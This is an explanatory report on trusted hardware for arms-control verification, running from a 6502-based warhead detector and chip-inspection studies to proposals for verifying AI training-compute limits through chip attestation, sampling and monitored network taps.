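### A warhead detector built on an Apple IIe

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes an information barrier that Kütt and Glaser built with the 6502, a 1970s processor. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think there may be no microprocessor better understood at that level.

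Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses an Apple IIe home computer connected to a gamma-ray detector to compare each item with a template. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which should take two to three minutes in a realistic inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. For each band, the computer calculates (M − T)²/T, where M is the measured count and T is the template's count, and then adds up the 12 results. An item fails if the total is above 100, a limit they chose arbitrarily and would leave negotiators to set. If a band has 10,000 counts in the template, a measurement of 10,200 adds 4 to the total, while a measurement of 11,100 adds 121, which is enough to fail the item by itself.

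They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added. The totals for the two groups were clearly distinct. This is good evidence that a 1970s processor is powerful enough for the job, although small laboratory sources are a much easier test than warheads.

One reason to trust the processor is that a computer this limited, running a program of about 4,000 bytes, has little spare capacity for hidden software. Kütt and Glaser also argue from the chip's age that a manufacturer around 1980 is unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat an instrument nobody had yet designed, and that such a flaw is unlikely to have gone unnoticed ever since.

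The argument from age is persuasive only if the chip really is that old. The 6502 is still in production, and a host could put a newer chip in an old package. The monitor therefore has to establish the chip's age or check its circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to study both approaches, using high-resolution X-ray microscopy to check the circuit. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt said that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

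Some of the prototype's other parts are modern. Kütt and Glaser designed two expansion cards for it, one to supply the detector's high voltage and one to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. The monitor would have to authenticate these cards as well. The template is secret, so the host needs a safe way to store it. Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards.

### Programmable chips

In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), engineers from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment compared the main types of processor, weighing the cost of each against its extraneous functions. A chip designed for one instrument can contain little beyond what that instrument uses, but it is expensive. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many functions the instrument doesn't need. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a compromise between the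 two. It leaves the factory as a grid of unconnected logic, and a configuration file called a bitstream turns it into a particular circuit.

An FPGA's manufacturer also doesn't know what circuit the customer will load, which makes it harder to plant a flaw aimed at that circuit. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) chose an FPGA because the parties could use the same hardware for several kinds of measurement. The parties would then not need separate authentication procedures for every instrument, and could reuse parts of the firmware.

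*The Integrity of FPGA Designs* distinguishes the manufacturer's silicon from the design that the user loads onto it, and inspectors have to check both. The parties can agree on the source files for the design, but the program that converts them into a bitstream is usually a closed commercial product of tens of gigabytes. That program could add something to the bitstream by mistake or because somebody had tampered with the program.

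*Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) describes an attempt to check a bitstream by turning it back into a netlist, which an open-source tool could do for one family of FPGAs. The researchers then used commercial software to test whether this netlist was equivalent to the original design.

Their first attempts failed. In an early trial, the software rejected even a simple counter that blinked a light, because the conversion program had removed one unnecessary storage element. In Brotz's terms, the method's sensitivity was too low. The method worked better when they simplified the design with open-source tools before the commercial program converted it. Their methods then detected the malicious changes they had inserted into a set of test circuits. But the equivalence software can't handle designs with millions of logic gates, and Cahill and colleagues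 assume the source design contains nothing malicious.

The silicon may be harder to check than the design. French, Schmidt and Dasu (2017), in *Initial approaches for discovery of undocumented functionality in FPGAs*, identified 1,136 undocumented modes in a single type of arithmetic unit on a commercial FPGA. They don't suggest that anyone put these there to deceive, but such modes are still a problem for a monitor who needs to know that a chip has no additional functions. *BRACE* points out that photographs of a chip don't capture the effects of the bitstream, so they can't rule out additional functions. It presents a tool that searches bitstreams for undocumented modes and tries to stop the chip from entering them.

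Inspectors also need to know that the approved design is still running during the measurement. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* describes a small circuit inside the FPGA that generates a sequence of numbers from a shared key. A device outside the FPGA generates the same sequence. The two sequences match while the approved configuration is running, so inspectors don't have to read out the configuration.

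### Comparing warheads without recording them

Glaser had earlier proposed taking electronics out of the secret measurement altogether, using a method he described with Barak and Goldston in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The warhead version shows that two objects are the same without recording what either looks like inside.

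One method of verifying warheads uses bubble detectors, which contain tiny liquid droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host first measures in private how many neutrons pass through a reference warhead, which both sides accept as real. Suppose a detector behind the densest part would record 1,500 bubbles and one near the edge 4,000. The host secretly preloads the first with 3,500 bubbles and the second with 1,000, so that each would total 5,000.

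The inspectors then place another warhead in the neutron beam. If it is identical to the reference, both detectors end up with about 5,000 bubbles, the number that empty detectors would record with no warhead in the way. The inspectors see a flat image with random variations of about 70 bubbles and learn nothing about the design. If a fake let 2,500 neutrons through its densest part, the first detector would end up with 6,000 bubbles.

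A host could still prepare a fake and a preload to match it. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set of preloaded detectors to use on the reference and which to use on the item under test. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of passing one round and about a 3 percent chance of passing five, with fresh preloads each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 95 percent after the fifth round.

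Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the idea at Sandia in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They particularly liked the inspectors' last-minute choice, which could also work with other types of detector. They also noted that a successful measurement leaves nothing secret in the detectors, so the host could in theory hand them over for examination. That would remove a serious obstacle, since inspectors normally can't examine the instrument that produced the result.

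They had several objections as well:

- The reference warhead has to be present at every measurement, and the inspectors need a reason to believe it is real. Otherwise, all the items could be identical and empty.
- A failed measurement reveals part of the preload. If the warhead is slightly out of line, its internal edges may appear in the image. If the neutron source never turned on, the inspectors would see the entire preload.
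- Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so the parties can't repeat it as freely as cryptographers repeat a calculation.

Experimenters have tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes and could clearly distinguish most of the altered patterns, but a warhead is much more complicated. The method largely removes the need to trust a computer, but the parties must instead guard a real warhead between inspections.

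### Looking for altered cells in real chips

Most instruments will still contain chips, and a monitor may want to check whether the factory made them according to the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors could do this, using four chips from successive manufacturing generations and their design files. Generations are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller features.

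The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team made ten changes to each design file instead, without telling the other team what it had changed or where. Each change affected one cell, a small group of transistors that usually performs a logical operation. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope and used software to look for cells that didn't match the file.

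| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In Brotz's terms, the sensitivity on the 28 nm chip was 99.98 percent, but the specificity was 70 percent. The software found every cell that the first team had added in place of filler, but missed three of the six cases where the team had replaced one working cell with another. Even the high sensitivity left many false alarms to check, because only about one in 50 flagged cells had changed.

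Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and better software would improve the results.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same images with better software, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. The software found all 40 changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

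However, they compared every type of cell in each generation and found some that look alike in the images but do different things. The 28 nm generation had five pairs that their method could not tell apart, and the 90 and 40 nm generations had one each. The 65 nm generation had no identical pairs but many close ones. The changes in the original test were chosen at random and happened to avoid the hardest cases. A perfect score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the method would catch a cheat who knows which cells look alike.

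Sharper images of the same kind may not help, because the similarity is mostly in the cells themselves. Other imaging techniques might distinguish some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive over a whole chip. They recommend that designers of security-critical chips avoid the lookalike cells, which should have little effect on area or performance. This only helps a monitor who can influence the design before the factory makes the chip.

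Both studies also assume that the design file is honest, so their methods would miss a hidden function in the original design.

### Cost and certainty as chips grow

Based on figures from Puschner and colleagues, imaging a million cells took about 75 hours at 90 nm and 25 hours at the newer 28 nm, because more cells fitted into each picture. But large chips have far more cells than the ones they studied. The imaged area of their 28 nm chip was slightly less than one square millimetre. At the same rate, a chip of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories make in one piece, would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years on one microscope, and produce around 300,000 false alarms. More microscopes and better software would shorten the work, but a newer generation of chips would have more and smaller cells in the same area.

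Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a random sample and must estimate the odds that the other chips were altered from the number of alterations they find in it.

Working out what a chip does also gets harder as the number of gates grows. People understand the whole circuit of the 6502 processor, whereas the equivalence-checking software that Cahill and colleagues used could not handle millions of gates. Parties that design an instrument together can choose a smaller chip, but they can't do that when they need to inspect a commercial processor that the host already uses.

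## What AI verification would ask of a vendor's chip

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train an AI model without first testing it for dangerous abilities. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that limit in about 290 days. The monitor might want every chip to report four things:

- its identity, which the monitor could compare with the vendor's sales records to notice missing chips
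- its location, to show that it was still in a declared data centre
- its software, to show that it was running what the host had declared
- the amount of computation it had done, which the monitor could add up across all the chips

### From a factory key to a signed report

The monitor can check a chip's identity and software from far away through attestation, which typically works like this:

1. At the factory, the vendor puts a secret key in the chip or has the chip generate one. The vendor then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to this particular chip.
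2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks the vendor's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. It refuses to load anything else.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
4. The monitor sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the random number, the hash and any other readings, such as a count of operations.
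6. The monitor checks the certificate with the vendor's public key and the report with the chip's. It then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The random number stops the host from resending an old report, and the hash reveals altered software. As with a sealed seismometer, a valid signature shows that a report is genuine, but the report could still be false.

Location is harder to verify, because a chip can't easily determine where it is. The monitor can time the chip's reply instead. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also add delay. A fast reply shows only that the chip's key is nearby, so a host that had extracted the key could put it in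 a computer near the monitor's server and keep the chip anywhere.

### Where the vendor has to be honest

Engineers call the component, key or company on which the other assurances depend a root of trust. Here it is largely the vendor, which could help either side cheat:

| What the vendor controls | How it could help the host | How it could help the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Include a hidden mode that undercounts operations | Include a hidden function that leaks the host's data |
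| Keys and certificates | Give the host copies of the keys, so that it can sign false reports | Give the monitor copies, so that it can fabricate a violation |
| Approval of firmware | Sign firmware that gives false hashes for software loaded later | Sign firmware that copies the host's models |
| Updates | Replace honest firmware after an inspection | Slow or disable the chips during a crisis |

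Which column matters depends on where the chip is. If American chips were in both countries' data centres, China would worry that the vendor was helping the United States as monitor in Chinese data centres and as host in American ones.

A chip can generate its own keys, as Simmons's seismic station was meant to. But the monitor would still rely on the vendor's certificate to know that a public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one.

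*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the parties might revoke the vendor's key and have the monitor approve firmware instead. That would limit what the vendor could do after the sale. The host might not like this any better, since a rival would then decide what firmware its chips could run. The parties would also still depend on the vendor's design for the revocation to work.

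### What engineers have proposed and what exists

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and the literature to describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use separate devices in the data centre, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

In the on-chip layer, the chips would sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. A host could still hide a training run by deleting the run's certificates. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure boot to force every chip to keep complete records, and they want the host to be unable to switch this off without leaving a trace. Developers have released a limited open-source version of such certificates. Nobody has solved the problem of identifying a model's weights, the numbers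 that make up the model, when the host disguises them.

The monitor may also want to test the host's model, which the host won't hand over. Confidential Computing, another feature of some chips, could let both sides supply encrypted data to a program that each has inspected. The hardware would run the program without showing either side the other's data, and release only an agreed result, such as "pass". This is an information barrier like the one designed for Mayak, but inside a commercial processor. Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these versions in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

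A more drastic proposal is to lock the chips so that they slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence confirming that they are complying. Locking could stop violations in data centres the monitor doesn't know about. It depends most heavily on the manufacturer, because a single way around the lock would defeat it and a hidden flaw in the lock could disable the host's data centres. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which some of the host's own chips issue the licences, and the monitor can see what is licensed but can't veto it.

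Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move the checking to a device attached to the AI chip. Early proposals emphasised tamper-proof servers that would block forbidden work. A 2025 version is closer to a network tap. It records some of the data that chips exchange and looks for discrepancies with what the host declared. The monitor then has to trust the attached device instead of the AI chip's own reports. The strongest versions require new hardware next to the chip, so the vendor would probably have to cooperate. Power meters and other analog sensors, the remaining hardware layer, require the least from the vendor.

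In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The unfinished tasks they listed included designing or finding suitable network taps, determining from the recorded data whether a group of chips had run only the declared work, and checking a scanned chip against its design. Puschner's and Dorschel's teams worked on that last problem with much smaller chips.

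Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a simpler tool, is further along. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. According to Nvidia, it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the end of November 2026. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the company shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone, so the tool's coverage equals under 3 percent of that year's shipments. The audits enforce one country's export rules, and a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

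Outsiders have checked some of the security features. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that one of Nvidia's main AI chips passed a US government standard for cryptographic equipment at Level 2, the second of four levels. A Chinese monitor may not be much reassured by an American certificate, and certified hardware has failed before. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own technologies of this type and those of its competitor AMD.

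Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws without a major effort, which could mean replacing millions of chips. They allow that existing features may already be secure enough. That seems optimistic for an agreement between rival states, since a state has far more resources to attack a chip than an individual does.

### China's objection to the H20

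China has already raised a host's objection to an American AI chip, even though no verification agreement exists. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the US government halted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks.

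The regulator suspected two functions, location tracking and remote shutdown. In the statement quoted by TRT World, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for both functions was mature. It did not describe any test of an H20. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the functions were built into the chip, but its evidence suggested at most that Nvidia could have built them in.

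Nvidia denied it the same day. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* quotes a spokesperson saying that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following week the company published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, addressed as much to Washington as to Beijing. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The company did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use.

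The argument about hackers is a good one against a secret switch, or one that a single party controls, but it doesn't help China certify the H20. Nvidia's denial came from the supplier, as did Grossi's assurances about the cameras at Karaj. China was in a better position than Iran because it could buy as many H20s as it liked and take them apart in private. But finding a hidden function among billions of transistors is extremely difficult, so the regulator had good reason to ask for documents too. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that the regulator required Nvidia to submit supporting materials, and that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

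No document could rule out a function that Nvidia might add later. The American bill that worried the regulator was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware or software, or simply periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

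The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer to the remote shutdown that China suspected.

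Nvidia has moved towards tracking. It launched its location software in December 2025 and said it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Customers could choose whether to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days later, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

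The regulator was right to see a risk in what Nvidia might do next, since within 16 months the company had turned an optional tool into a condition for some foreign customers. None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor.

China may have had commercial motives too, much as Iran had political ones at Karaj. Chinese companies make competing chips, and *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts their share of China's AI server market at 41 percent in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. American export controls explain at least some of that decline, so we can't tell from these figures how much the security objection mattered.

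If the trend continues, an American monitor in China would mostly have to authenticate Chinese chips, and would have the same doubts about Huawei that China has about Nvidia.

The suspected functions are also close to what verification would require. An agreement could make location reporting legitimate by listing it, as the INF Memorandum listed the equipment for Votkinsk. The host would then have to confirm that the chip reported its location to the agreed party, in the agreed form, and did nothing else. In 2025 no such list existed, so any tracking would have been surveillance by a foreign state.

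### How an AI chip differs from a treaty instrument

The American X-ray machine and the Russian AVNG each clearly belonged to one side, whereas an AI chip comes from a company that is not a party to the agreement but has to obey one party's laws. Nvidia is applying new American rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and describes protecting US national security as a core priority. In November 2026 it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A company can do all this without planting anything in its chips, but China could hardly treat that company as neutral.

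An AI chip used for verification would be both the monitoring instrument and the item the agreement limits. A neutron detector was used only for monitoring, so a host that disliked it lost nothing by leaving it in storage. AI chips train the host's models and so have constant access to its most valuable secrets. The Soviet Union could shield parts of a missile from CargoScan, but a host can't shield its data from the chip that processes it. Security features can also slow a chip or delay its release, and Baker and colleagues report that hardware companies are reluctant to accept that.

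Scale is another difficulty. Kütt and Glaser hoped to check every transistor on a 1970s processor, but inspectors couldn't do that on an AI chip, which has billions. The Americans brought three neutron detectors to a Soviet airport, whereas an agreement on AI might cover millions of chips. If 4 million of them had a security flaw that no update could fix, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

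A chip vendor can send new firmware to thousands of chips overnight, and even an update that works as intended makes every earlier inspection out of date. A monitor would face the same choice as the IAEA, between accepting unreviewed patches and leaving known vulnerabilities unfixed, and might face it as often as once a week.

Finally, commercial chips go out of date quickly, whereas Sandia's neutron detectors lasted from the INF Treaty to New START. By the time two governments had spent several years examining an AI chip, the host's newest data centres would probably use its successor.

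### Whether the comparison still holds

Baker and colleagues think that states can manage these differences. They found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified, and their layers are meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses, so a monitor wouldn't have to rely entirely on the vendor. They also limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. This makes the task easier, because a host hiding a large training run would have to alter many chips, and a monitor could catch it by examining relatively few.

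Suppose the host has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. A monitor that took apart 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost $9 million, or 0.3 percent of the value of the whole data centre. Having many chips to sample can therefore help the monitor if its examiners can recognise an alteration, but not if the vendor put the same hidden function in every chip.

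Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more doubtful about applying arms control to AI. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helped build the American instrument of 2000. Their main objection is that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and needs less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

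Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI systems and don't discuss chips as treaty instruments. Their objection is strongest against an agreement about how a model behaves, since even the most trustworthy chip can only confirm that somebody ran a test, not that the test was any good. It is weaker against a limit on computation, because engineers can measure a chip's location, power use and operations. The point about infrastructure is also less persuasive for training runs that need thousands of chips for months. Fujimoto and Benz still use nuclear arms control as their main guide, partly because it has the longest record of rival superpowers building verification that both could accept.

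The role of private companies is a harder obstacle. In the nuclear cases, a party that distrusted an instrument could veto the design or ask for a simpler one. An AI agreement would begin with millions of chips already installed, designed by companies that had no reason to satisfy a foreign inspector. Adding authentication late at Rokkasho raised costs significantly, which suggests that retrofitting these chips would be expensive even if every vendor cooperated. The comparison with jointly designed instruments mostly fails for chips already in use. It is more useful for future chips, if governments can agree on what they need before vendors finish the designs.

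## Which practices could carry over to AI chips

Several practices from the nuclear cases don't require the parties to design anything together, so governments could apply some of them to AI chips already in data centres. Others make more sense if the monitor puts a simpler device next to the AI chip instead of relying on the chip's own reports.

### Lists and documents

The INF Memorandum listed the equipment for each site, and the treaty's protocol banned the equipment from having any function unconnected with the inspections. Governments could hardly apply that ban to an AI chip, which customers buy because it can compute almost anything. They could instead list what the chip's verification features may send out, such as the chip's identity, a hash of its software and a count of operations, and specify how often and to whom. The host would then have clear grounds to object if those features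 sent anything else.

The list has to limit how often chips report, because reports that look harmless individually can reveal more together. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a monitor could analyse stored reports years later with better AI. He wants hosts to be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. A yearly yes-or-no answer on whether a data centre stayed under 10^26 operations would reveal far less than daily counts from 10,000 chips. But producing that answer would still require adding up the chips' counts, so the parties would need an information barrier around the system that adds them.

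Documentation before use would work fairly well for firmware. Both governments could compile the vendor's source code and compare the result with the firmware on the chips, as American specialists recommended for warhead-measuring instruments. The governments would have to repeat this after every update.

Documents are less useful for checking the silicon. A vendor may refuse to show its designs to a foreign government, and some parts of a chip may come from other companies. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed protections from design through manufacturing and found that no single technique was sufficient. They suggest combining several, concentrating on the most critical chips, and having neutral authorities check manufacturers' data without exposing trade secrets. That could help with future chips, but the United States and China would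 have to agree on a neutral authority, which would be another party that both countries would have to trust.

### Buying chips and taking them apart

The Soviet side bought one of three American neutron detectors to study. A host can buy hundreds of AI chips anonymously and take some apart, which could reveal an extra radio or a chip that differs from the others.

It would be much less likely to find a function that the vendor built into the design. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods for finding hidden circuits don't work on off-the-shelf chips, because the buyer has neither the design nor a reference copy known to be clean. The paper proposes a test for microprocessors that needs no reference copy. Some alterations may be invisible even under a microscope. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) cites a demonstration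 in which researchers changed only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, without adding circuitry or changing the layout.

The monitor has a different reason to take chips apart, which is to find out whether the host has altered some of them, perhaps to make them undercount operations. It could pick chips at random from the racks. If the host has altered a share p of the chips, and the examiners recognise an altered chip with probability d, the chance of finding at least one among n chips is

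P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

Suppose the host has altered 1 percent of 100,000 chips, and each chip costs $30,000:

| Altered chips that examiners recognise | Chips taken apart | Chance of finding at least one | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 95% | $9 million |
| One in ten | 300 | 26% | $9 million |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 95% | $90 million |

Perfect examination is unrealistic. At the imaging speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing the lowest layer of 300 large chips would take about 1,000 microscopes running for a year. Examiners would have to use quicker methods, which would miss more.

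On the other hand, a host that altered only 1 percent of its chips, or 1,000 of them, would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations on those chips, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each. To finish within a year, it would have to alter about 8,000. Examiners who recognise only one altered chip in ten would then have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300. Random selection therefore protects fairly well against a large hidden training run, even with mediocre examiners.

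These figures don't apply to a hidden function that the vendor put in every chip. If examiners miss it in the first chip, they will probably miss it in the other 299, as they would with copies of a treaty instrument.

The host may also object to handing over chips that have processed its models, much as nuclear hosts keep any instrument that has measured a warhead. AI chips may be easier to clear, because their main memory loses its contents without power. Cankaya describes how a monitor could check that no earlier data remains in memory by filling it with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces back. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, but hours for their solid-state drives. Some storage might be impossible to erase completely.

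### Seals, guards and disputes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes visits modelled on START inspections in its *Summary* (2026). Inspectors would count the chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras, and governments could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

Joint seals would suit spare chips in a storeroom, as they suited the neutron detectors. They would be a nuisance on running servers, because if 5 percent of 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to break seals about 14 times a day. Seals also can't stop somebody from installing new firmware over the network. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, therefore treats them as only one layer of defence and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the verification equipment for the foreseeable future.

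An AI agreement would need rules for faults even more than the INF Treaty did, because it would involve many more measurements. If a monitor checked 10,000 pieces of work a day and one in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, the parties would have about one possible violation to discuss each day. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the host cheated, the software malfunctioned or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Ignoring such failures would make it easy for a host to pass off cheating as a fault, but treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

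Cankaya proposes testing the system for common innocent faults beforehand, then agreeing on a series of steps in which the host discloses more and more until the parties can identify the cause. The parties should also limit how many faults they tolerate from the monitor's equipment, because each deliberate failure can leak one bit of information. A default rule would also help. A Soviet railcar could leave if CargoScan stayed broken, and an AI agreement could similarly let a data centre keep running during an investigation. Neither the INF Memorandum nor Cankaya's proposal settles who decides what caused a fault.

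### A simple device, or two that must agree

If neither side can fully check an AI chip, the parties could take the important measurement with a device they can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and using a separate data centre that both sides have verified. It estimates that this could be possible within a few years, with serious effort.

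Nuclear engineers have built simple devices of this kind, including the warhead detector with a 1970s processor, but that processor is too slow to keep up with a data centre's network traffic. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, and the processor runs at about a million cycles a second, so it would have to handle 12,500 bytes in every cycle. Such a chip could still read a power meter, store a count or compare two short numbers.

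Simple chips can also be used to check the work of fast ones. Suppose the host claims that a certain model produced a certain answer. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device sends the model and the question, but not the claimed answer, to a fast AI chip that the monitor doesn't trust. Without the claimed answer, the fast chip has to do the calculation to produce a match. The small device then compares the two answers. As a precedent, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, whose small "sentry" rechecks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. Its designers described the prototype's circuit in only 3,543 lines of code.

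The fast chip could still be used to cheat if it received the claimed answer some other way, such as by radio, or if its hidden function recognised the question. Isolating the chip and choosing questions at random make both harder.

Alternatively, each side could install its own device to measure the same thing, and they could accept a reading only when the two devices match. If the host understated the computation or the monitor invented a violation, the readings would differ. Simmons similarly proposed that the host and monitor each sign the same seismic data.

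Paired devices have their own weaknesses. If a host diverts power around both meters, both will give the same false reading. They might also share a flawed component from one supplier. When their readings differ, neither side learns which device is wrong. A third device from another country could resolve the discrepancy if both sides believe its owner is independent.

### The Glass Perimeter

Inspectors can measure how highly a plant enriched its uranium long after the work is done. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces, so a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip. The monitor therefore needs records made while the chip is working.

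Sandia's box at Springfields copied the data that passed between a plant's scale and its computer. Cankaya proposes doing this with the network traffic of AI servers, in a design that had acquired the nickname "Glass Perimeter" by August 2026. It would work like this:

1. A network tap, which the monitor trusts, captures everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each block of data and signs it. It sends out only the signed hashes.
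3. An optical splitter copies this outgoing signal to the host, which recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the data. If the tap had sent anything else, the host would notice.
4. The host's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and changes its timing, to remove anything hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the monitor confirm that the hashes are unchanged.
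5. The host stores the original data. The monitor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the host has to put the matching data into a small, isolated computer cluster inside the data centre.
6. Computers trusted by the host, the monitor and a third party each repeat the declared work and check it against the agreed rules. The result leaves the cluster only if they agree.

Splitters and similar parts without digital logic are the only components that both sides have to trust. Each side also has to trust its own processors, but not the other side's. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, and either side can inspect it under a microscope.

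This largely avoids the problem of the last private inspection. The host doesn't need to look inside the monitor's tap as long as it can see everything that comes out. The hash depends entirely on the data, so the tap can't hide a message in it. The tap might be able to hide one in the signature, as Simmons found, so the parties should choose a signature scheme that gives the signer no choice over the signature's value.

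Messages leaving the servers can also hide information in details such as port numbers and timing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose overwriting those details with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the numbers, each would commit to a number and then reveal it, and the device would combine the two. The component that overwrites the details is called an "active warden", an idea they trace to a 1984 paper by Simmons. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

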